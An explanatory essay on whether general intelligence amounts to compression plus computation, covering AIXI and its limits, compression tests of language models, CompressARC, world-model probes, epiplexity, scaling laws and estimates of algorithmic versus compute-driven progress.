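1. Doing well in an unfamiliar world requires only prediction and planning.
2. AIXI does both as well as any agent could, and its definition is only a few lines long.
3. So with unlimited computation, no further cleverness in the algorithm would be necessary.
4. So real systems fall short of the ideal only because they lack computation.

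Hutter comes close to the conclusion when he writes that "we have reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions". *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) concludes from AIXI that a general compressor should be the main goal of research on general intelligence.

Unlimited computation makes perfect chess easy because the rules state the problem exactly. Hutter notes that it does not by itself make driving a car easy, because nobody has stated that problem as exactly. AIXI provides an exact statement that covers driving, chess and every other problem with a computable environment, so no undiscovered ingredient is necessary in principle if the first two premises hold.

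However, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Perfect chess also has a very short definition, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. That definition doesn't help anyone write a good chess program for a real computer. Two programs with the same hardware can play at very different levels because one wastes less of its search on hopeless moves. So even if the ideal has a short definition, the choice of method can matter enormously for any system that falls short of it.

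### The cost of the ideal agent

AIXI is uncomputable because it relies on the same infinite collection of programs as Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that would follow. Some programs would overestimate the reward, so AIXI*tl* first searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that provably never do so. For each decision, it then runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

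By these estimates, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within its limits that has such a proof. But there are about 2^*l* programs of length *l*, so each decision takes roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps. With *l* = 100 bits, about 12 letters of text, and *t* = a billion steps, a supercomputer doing 4 × 10¹⁷ steps per second would need about 100 trillion years for one decision. The initial search for proofs would take even longer. Because the number of steps grows exponentially with *l*, faster hardware would help very little.

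Almost everything difficult about intelligence is therefore in that factor of 2^*l*. Hutter's example of a coded message illustrates this. Breaking the widely used RSA code means finding the two prime numbers whose product is the public key. This is easy for AIXI, which needs little experience to learn the task because a very short program can describe it. That program is extremely slow to run, which doesn't matter for AIXI because it has unlimited computation, but is the whole difficulty for any system with limited computation.

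Researchers have built narrower versions of AIXI that need less computation. Franz describes one that learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker without being programmed for any of them. It could do so because it considered only patterns that depend on a limited stretch of recent history. Franz doubts that the method would extend much further.

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that no short computable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee. Powerful computable predictors exist, but they have to be complicated. For any computable predictor, a programmer can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of the bit it predicts. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every bit of the program's output wrong. Few natural processes work like that, so a short predictor that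 suited the patterns in our world might still do very well, but a designer would have to find one.

### Acting on predictions

A common objection to compression tests is that they don't measure the ability to act. Legg and Hutter, who accept much of the theory, say that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". A young child, for example, knows a lot about getting around a room but would be very bad at compressing an encyclopedia.

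In principle, decision theory can turn predictions into actions, as AIXI does, but this takes further computation. If an agent has 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead by brute force means considering 10²⁰ sequences. The agent would still have to do that work even if its predictor were perfect and took no computation to run. Efficient planning is therefore a separate problem from compression. This matters for the resource view because we can't assume that every improvement in method is "better compression".

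Acting also provides worse information than watching. Someone who predicts tomorrow's weather finds out the answer whether or not the prediction was right, but someone who takes a job doesn't find out how the other job would have gone. Likewise, AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never takes.

Some mistakes also leave no chance to learn. Hutter imagines an environment in which the first action leads either to the highest reward forever or to none forever, and a second environment in which the results are swapped. No agent can do well in both, because it learns which environment it is in only after its first action has fixed its rewards. Similarly, a robot that has to learn from scratch to recharge its battery may work perfectly until the battery is flat and then never work again. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in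 abilities, like the reflexes of animals. Success therefore depends partly on abilities that extra computation doesn't supply.

### The choice of reference machine

Leike and Hutter found a deeper problem with the second premise, that AIXI acts as well as any agent could. The choice of reference machine has only a limited effect on compression and prediction, but it can almost entirely determine how well AIXI acts.

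Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary reference machine and any computable way of behaving, however foolish. They then construct a second machine on which a very short program describes a world that is normal as long as the agent behaves in the foolish way, but gives no reward ever again after a single departure from it. With this second machine, AIXI gives that world so much weight that it never departs from the foolish behaviour unless it expects almost no reward from continuing. Because the world looks normal in the meantime, AIXI never receives any evidence that departing wouldn't end its rewards. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

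For example, suppose AIXI earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it stick to a strategy that gets a third of the bits right, when tossing a coin would get half.

For prediction, the two machines can be very similar. If AIXI departs from the foolish behaviour only when it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward, the second machine needs about seven extra bits to run any program written for the first. Switching to the second machine would raise the limit on mistakes by about seven for Solomonoff's predictor, but it can lower AIXI's Legg-Hutter score almost to the minimum. More computation wouldn't help, since AIXI already has an unlimited amount.

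Like the agent, the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable choice can give almost the highest score to any computable behaviour, including doing nothing. They conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

Researchers have not found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural, though a defender can answer that nobody would choose one this contrived. One proposal would accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and that may be true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail.

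Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. With any reference machine, such an agent's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour, given where its past actions have left it, can eventually shrink towards zero. But Leike and Hutter warn that the agent has to try actions it calculates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and that it may walk into a trap where even the best possible behaviour earns almost no reward. So an agent with unlimited computation still needs either good starting assumptions or a world where it can recover from bad experiments.

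### One method or every method

AIXI's short definition may also be misleading, because AIXI can be read as a collection of all possible narrow methods with a short rule for choosing among them. It succeeds at chess because one of the programs it considers describes chess, and at driving because another describes traffic. The choice is more explicit in AIXI*tl*, which at each decision runs every eligible program and follows whichever gives the highest estimate. That program could be a chess specialist on one occasion and a driving specialist on the next. On this reading, AIXI provides little support for the idea that general intelligence is a single compact method.

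A defender of the compact view can fairly say that the short rule makes the system general, since the narrow programs would be useless without it. The rule is easy to write down, but running it takes a lot of computation. It can be so simple because it tries everything, and a system that can't try everything needs some way to choose which methods to try first. Hutter disagrees in theory with researchers who think intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, but he writes that in practice designers should provide special-purpose algorithms from the very beginning to reduce the computation.

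## Whether better compressors reason and generalise better

Nobody can build the ideal agent, but compression might still explain the abilities of real systems. If it does, systems that compress data better should also reason better and cope better with unfamiliar data. Language models are convenient for testing this because training them to predict text also trains them to compress it. Training raises the probability the model gives to the words that actually come next, and a word with a higher probability can be encoded in fewer bits.

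### Text models that compress pictures and sound

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter, tested language models on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece by arithmetic coding, using the model's predictions. Their main model was Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained almost entirely on text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size, so lower is better.

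| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Images, counting the compressor's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, for any file | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 70.7% |
| PNG, for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 58.5% |
| FLAC, for sound | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 61.9% |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters), trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 216.5% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% | 262.2% |
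| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 23.6% | 1,454.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,048% |

The largest Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although engineers had designed those formats for images and audio. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed, so it had to pick up the regularities of each image from the few hundred bytes it had already read. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images, because confident wrong predictions add many bits to the compressed file. Chinchilla had apparently learned something more general than the patterns of English, perhaps how to spot and continue patterns in whatever it reads. Larger versions of Chinchilla also compressed all three kinds of data better, as we would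 expect if the resource view is right.

The results in the last column look much worse. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed images and the model needed to decompress them are together about 140 times the size of the original images. At the compression rates in the table, the model would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of images before its savings over PNG made up for its size. Anyone who says that the model has found short rules has to count that size, as the Hutter Prize does. Sending an untrained network instead avoids most of that size, but then the sender and receiver both have to train it.

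### Compression and test scores

Compressing photographs well is not the same as reasoning. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared compression and reasoning in 31 public language models, all of them now old. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. They then averaged each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

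Models that needed fewer bits scored higher. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the models fell exactly on a straight line. The fitted line typically predicted a model's average score to within about three points, and it also fitted two models with unusual designs. This result is impressive because test scores are noisy, and small changes in a question's wording can move them by a few points.

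However, larger and better-trained models are likely to improve at both compression and tests, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The correlation also depends on which text is compressed. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. If compression measured one general ability, compression of almost any rich text should predict the scores. Differences in how much mathematics and code the models were trained on could explain the weaker results, but then the measure would partly reflect a model's training data.

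Later work also suggests that compression depends partly on specialisation. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) found that adding a small set of parameters trained on one subject area doubled a model's compression of text written by language models in that area. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether results for ordinary language apply to code, which has strict syntax and explicitly defined abstractions.

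Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, but their training data seemed to include practice questions and even test questions. Huang and colleagues therefore left them out when fitting the line between compression and mathematics scores.

A more serious limit is that the study covered only base models, which have been trained to predict text and nothing else. Developers train most models further to answer questions and solve problems. This makes a model worse at compressing arbitrary text, because it is no longer trained to predict how any given web page continues, but it can make the model much better at reasoning. So bits per character, measured on text that resembles the test, are a good guide to ability among base models trained in broadly the same way, but a poor guide to how a base model compares with a version of it trained to solve problems.

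### Solving puzzles by compression alone

A correlation can't isolate the effect of compression, but an experiment that removes nearly everything else comes closer. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built CompressARC to solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which Chollet designed to test learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

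CompressARC begins each puzzle with a fresh network of only 76,000 parameters, set to random values. It has learned nothing from other puzzles or from text. It then works as follows:

1. The network turns a set of random numbers into a complete puzzle, including the missing answer.
2. CompressARC estimates how long a program would have to be to print the puzzle this way. It adds the bits needed to specify the random numbers to the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes in the known grids. The missing grid can contain anything, so it adds no bits.
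3. It adjusts the network and the random numbers to make this total smaller, and repeats the process 2,000 times.
4. It gives whatever the network now prints in the missing grid as its answer.

CompressARC is based on the idea that a short program can print all the known grids correctly only if it uses something like the hidden rule, and that such a program will probably fill the gap correctly too. With about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card, it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of an easier public set. It solved more the longer it ran. The puzzles' organisers gave it third prize among the year's papers, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls its generalisation remarkable for such a small network.

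Other methods scored higher than CompressARC. Systems based on language models had already reached 87.5%, and a brute-force search through possible rules had solved 40% of a different set of ARC puzzles. But those systems drew on huge amounts of text or on a list of candidate rules. It is surprising that CompressARC works at all without either, since an ordinary image network that learned only from the examples in each puzzle solved 0.75%.

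That comparison doesn't isolate compression, because Liao and Gu also built a lot of knowledge into their network. It treats a puzzle the same way when the colours are swapped, the grids rotated or the examples reordered, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a picture by one pixel. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to help design these features. In the terms of the formal theory, they chose a reference machine on which typical ARC rules have short descriptions, which helped the network find those rules by compression.

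### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

If good prediction required understanding, a model that predicted some part of the world almost perfectly would have to know how that part works. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training transformers on sequences of turns from taxi journeys in Manhattan, without showing them a map. One model, trained on shortest routes, almost always chose a legal next turn and found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

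However, legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. The model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 for recognising this. When they forced detours by replacing one turn in ten with the legal turn that the model rated least likely, it completed only 6% of journeys correctly.

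A model trained on random routes completed every route in the test. It was larger and had more data, but its size can't be the main explanation, because a model of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes completed only 4%. Random routes probably helped because they include streets that a sensible driver would avoid. Yet even the random-route model scored only 0.50 for recognising that two routes had reached the same place, and its directions implied a map with impossible streets and flyovers.

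Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied the same idea to planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, until its predictions of the planets' positions had an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. None was close to Newton's, and some did not involve distance at all. The procedure was not at fault, because it recovered Newton's law when a model was given the true masses, positions and speeds.

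Experiments with the board game Othello gave a clue to what such models learn. Models trained on Othello moves often put pieces in the wrong places when reconstructing the board, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The models had kept roughly the information needed to predict the next legal move and had lost other details.

A defender of the compression theory can reasonably reply that the planet model is a bad compressor by the standard of minimum description length, which counts the model's length as well as its errors. A program that simulates Newton's law would be far shorter than 109 million parameters, so the planet model's failure doesn't show that good compressors lack understanding. But ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, so this reply also implies that low prediction error is not enough to show that a model has found the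 short rule.

The failure was also easier to fix than it first seemed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) noticed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the planet model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions are close together. In a simplified version of the problem, adding more data helped the model learn this less and less, while cutting the number of symbols to 128 helped a great deal. They then gave a model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors.

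What this model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, it represented the size and shape of the orbit almost perfectly, as Johannes Kepler did when he described orbits as ellipses. With only the last two, it represented Newton's forces almost perfectly instead. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and speed, but they are too few to fit an ellipse directly.

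The Kepler-like model predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. So choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have meant rejecting the one that represented forces. Both models captured real regularities, but an ellipse wouldn't help much if a passing star pulled the planet off course, whereas Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to generalise better in such cases, although they did not test this. They also knew which law they were looking for when they shortened the model's memory, and someone trying to discover an unknown law would not have that help.

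### Whether the shortest rule is the right one to look for

The defence of compression assumes that the shortest adequate rule is the most likely to hold in new cases. Michael Timothy Bennett disputes this in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). He calls a hypothesis weak if it is compatible with many possible cases. It must still give exactly the right answers in the cases already seen, so "anything can happen" does not qualify. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) states the principle as "explanations should be no more specific than necessary".

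Suppose a spreadsheet has a built-in function, MON, that gives the right parking charge on Mondays, while a formula that works every day takes three lines. Someone who has seen only Monday's charges can explain them either way. MON is shorter, but the formula covers more cases, so it is weaker in Bennett's sense and better at predicting Tuesday's charge. The spreadsheet's built-in functions affect how long a rule is, but not which days it covers. However fast its hardware was, a learner that always prefers the shortest rule would keep choosing MON until it saw a charge for another day.

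Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, no other way of choosing a hypothesis matches weakness on every task and beats it on some. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypothesis generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest, so the shortest rule is not always best. But the proof depends heavily on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Solomonoff's method treats patterns with short programs as more likely, and anyone who thinks our world is like that has no reason to make Bennett's assumption. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), which contrasts the two approaches, also says that simple rules tend to generalise well. Simplicity may therefore be a useful sign that a rule will generalise well, even if it isn't the cause.

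### What a learner with limited computation can find

Even if the shortest rule is the right one, a learner may be unable to find it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the usual measures of information are misleading about this because they ignore how much computation the learner can do.

Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that looks random. Cryptographers rely on generators whose output no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. The existence of such generators rests on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the seed is 256 bits long, the output a million bits and the generator's code 2,000 bits, the output is extremely compressible by two measures. Its Kolmogorov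 complexity is at most about 2,256 bits, since the code and the seed are enough to print it. Its Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees it, is at most 256 bits, because only the seed is random.

A learner without the seed can't compress the generator's output at all. If a fast program could predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, it could also distinguish the output from random bits, and by the definition of the generator no fast program can do that. The learner could try every seed, but there are about 10⁷⁷ of them, and a supercomputer testing 4 × 10¹⁷ a second would need about 10⁵² years.

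Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only programs that run within some time limit, and choose the one that gives the minimum description length. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with that time limit can extract. The average length of the data when encoded with the program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random. For the generator's output, the best fast program gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each bit. That program is tiny, so the epiplexity is close to zero, while the time-bounded entropy is almost exactly a million bits. A learner with limited computation therefore has almost nothing to learn from the string, even though the string has a very short description.

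Standard measures of information can also understate what a model has learned. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from its rules and a short training procedure by playing against itself. Because those instructions determine nearly everything it learned, the measures imply that its training produced almost no information. Yet its network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics that nobody could get from the rules without an enormous amount of computation.

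Something similar may explain another result in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. A small language model improved its answers by putting up to ten yes-or-no questions to a stronger model. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Ten yes-or-no answers can only pick out one possibility in 1,024, so the small model often lacked only a little information. Working out those answers may still take a much more capable model.

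Data that are harder to compress can teach a model more. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on records of chess games in two orders. In one, the moves came before the final position, so the model could work out the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first and the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order left more unpredictable bits but also had higher epiplexity, perhaps because the model needed a better understanding of the board. With little computation, the difference disappeared. A model with a low error on easy data may therefore have learned very little. This doesn't contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, who compared different models on the same text.

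Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, but that structure may be useless for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues can only estimate it, for example by adding up how far a network's errors during training exceed its final error. The estimate therefore depends on how well the network learns. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that existing estimation methods don't provide a signal that takes little compute and can be used to train a model directly.

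More computation usually raises epiplexity, which supports the resource view, but how much it helps depends on the data. Finzi and colleagues showed this by training language models to predict what a random row of 64 on-or-off cells, like those of Rule 110, would look like after 48 steps under three different rules. Each rule is a table of eight bits, so all three have equally short descriptions. The models quickly learned Rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns. Under Rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and apparent randomness, they kept improving with more computation, while under Rule 30 they made no progress.

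## How much AI progress came from computing power and how much from algorithms

Extra computation did not help models learn Rule 30, but language models have predicted text better and become more capable as developers used more compute to train them. Over the same years, researchers also found better ways to design and train the models. The resource view requires most of this progress to have come from compute, and the available estimates differ widely on whether it did.

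### The case for compute

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the machine learning pioneer Rich Sutton, makes the best-known case for computing power. Sutton argues that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. The lesson is bitter because researchers had often favoured the methods that were beaten. Many tried to give chess programs the concepts that strong players use, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where built-in knowledge usually helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a simpler method with more computation overtook it.

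This is advice about which methods to choose, so it doesn't imply that methods are unimportant. Gwern's scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that simple methods will produce intelligence at enormous scale. Gwern's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020 with nearly the same design as GPT-2 but with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, while GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that nobody had designed.

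Jacob Cannell, an engineer who compares brains with artificial networks, makes the even broader claim that total training compute explains how brains and networks rank in intelligence. For a brain, that total is its operations per second multiplied by its learning time. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 30 years of learning comes to about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so by this theory it should rank somewhat below an adult human and far above a mouse.

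The theory is attractive because it explains so much with one number, but it is hard to test. Estimates of the brain's operations per second differ by factors of a hundred or more, so the theory can be made to fit almost any ranking. It's also unclear what it means to rank GPT-3 above a mouse, which can find food and avoid cats. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, some 40 times the human total, without producing a superhuman reasoner. Cannell could answer, surely correctly, that some learning methods get more from each operation than others, but then training compute alone no longer explains the ranking.

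### What ten times more compute does to prediction error

A scaling law is a measured formula that relates a model's prediction error to the resources that went into it. Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues published influential ones for language models in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained Chinchilla, fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

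L is the average error per token. This is the code length from the weather example, but measured with natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

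Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times more compute can increase model size and data by any two factors that multiply to ten. Under this formula, it is best to make the model about 2.8 times larger and use about 3.5 times more text. The errors due to model size and data then both shrink by about 30%, while E stays the same. The reducible error, which is everything above E, is therefore proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154.

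For a model that makes the best use of 10²⁴ operations, the formula gives an error of about 1.91, of which 1.69 is E. Ten times more compute lowers the error to about 1.85, and a hundred times more lowers it to about 1.80. The first tenfold increase raises the probability that the model typically assigns to the actual next token from about 15% to 16%.

The exponent depends on the data and on how the developer divides text into tokens. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 in small transformers. With that exponent, ten times more compute removes 19% of the reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times more compute, compared with 90 times for Hoffmann's exponent.

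Small reductions in error have accompanied large gains in ability, so these returns are not as bad as they look. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using this error as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor. OpenAI measured its models' errors on internal code kept out of training. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could productively use a chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Over that range, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%.

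Pachocki adds that nobody could easily have known in advance which abilities would appear at which error. So a scaling law can predict a model's error before training without predicting what the model will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi questions whether the lower error caused the jump in mathematics, because many other things were improving at the same time.

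### Ability and the logarithm of compute

To relate compute to ability, researchers need a scale for ability that works for both weak and strong models. A single test is usually too hard to distinguish between weak models or too easy to distinguish between strong ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It gives each model one number for ability and each test one for difficulty, so that a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

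A single number per model predicted most test scores fairly well, but it is a simplification. Some Claude models, for example, did better than their numbers predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that involved images.

Ho and colleagues then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so differences in ability should reflect scale. They described the relationship like this:

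ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to ability, whether the developer goes from 10²² to 10²³ operations or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Ability therefore grows with the logarithm of compute, and each further gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, going from GPT-4's ability to GPT-5's without better methods would take roughly 500 times more compute.

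Whether this counts as slow growth depends on the scale. Another measure of ability is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that time horizons grow roughly exponentially with scores on their scale. Ten times more compute therefore adds a constant amount to a model's score but makes its time horizon about four times longer. Logarithmic growth in one test-based score doesn't mean that the practical value of more compute is running out.

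### Counting better methods as compute

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as equivalent compute. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the compute, it is worth a tenfold increase in compute. Multiplying actual compute by this gain gives effective compute. By one early estimate, developers in 2019 could match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute.

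In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. They fitted a modified version of Hoffmann's formula to hundreds of historical models. Their version replaced the number of parameters and the amount of data with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year, so that a model could perform like a larger one from an earlier year. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods made compute about 22,000 times more effective, while actual compute grew about ten million times. On a logarithmic scale, better methods supplied a little under two-fifths of the growth in effective compute, which is the product of the two gains.

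The effects of compute and methods are hard to separate in historical data, though, because the developers with the most compute also tended to use the newest methods. A statistical fit may therefore attribute to methods gains that came from compute, or the reverse. One critic, Whitfill, argues that correcting for this could shrink the estimated gain roughly tenfold.

The comparison of Llama families helps with this problem because it provides an estimate of how much compute helps. Ho and colleagues subtracted compute's contribution to find how fast *b* was rising. Among the most capable models, it rose by about 0.30 a year, equivalent to about six times more compute every year. These models improved by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods and data would account for slightly more than half of the improvement.

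The range around the sixfold figure is enormous, from no gain at all to 50 times a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*:

| Llama family used to measure *k* | *k* | Ability added by ten times more compute | Implied algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20 times |

The calculation in effect treats algorithmic progress as whatever improvement remains after subtracting the contribution of compute, so the less compute seems to help, the larger the share assigned to algorithms. Each family contained only four models.

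Estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better training data, although choosing better text is neither more compute nor a better learning procedure. Most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but one newer dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI performance on exams and contests by about one standard deviation of human performance. If so, sixfold annual progress in methods would add about three-quarters of a standard deviation a year without any extra training compute. Redwood Research warns that the estimate has large error bars, and it rests partly on the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may not be typical.

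### Progress at nearly constant training compute

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his early scaling laws did much to persuade people of the importance of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports, from remarks by Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish, that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

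A rough calculation supports Kaplan. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations used about two and a half times as much compute as Meta's largest model of 2024. At the average Llama slope, that increase raises ability by about 0.15, which is less than four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. The two models are about two years apart, and the best models improved by much more than that in the meantime. The comparison uses models from different companies, and the slope may have changed since, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference.

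Much of the improvement came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This can make a model far more capable without lowering its pretraining error. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

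| Model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored lower than o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores rising from 130 to 133 to 140 while their pretraining errors hardly differed. The close link between compression and test scores that Huang and colleagues found in base models doesn't extend to models like these.

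But reinforcement learning also takes compute, as does generating a long chain of thought each time somebody uses the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, roughly when such models arrived. Reasoning models were a new method that made additional computation useful, so it would be misleading to credit the gains to algorithms alone.

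Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI attributes the faster improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts that it is.

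The evidence therefore supports Kaplan's statement if "compute" means the operations in the final training run. It doesn't show that compute in general stopped mattering, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource. Developers also use compute to run models, make training data with other models and do experiments, and the figure for the final run doesn't necessarily include any of that.

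### Improvements that pay off only at scale

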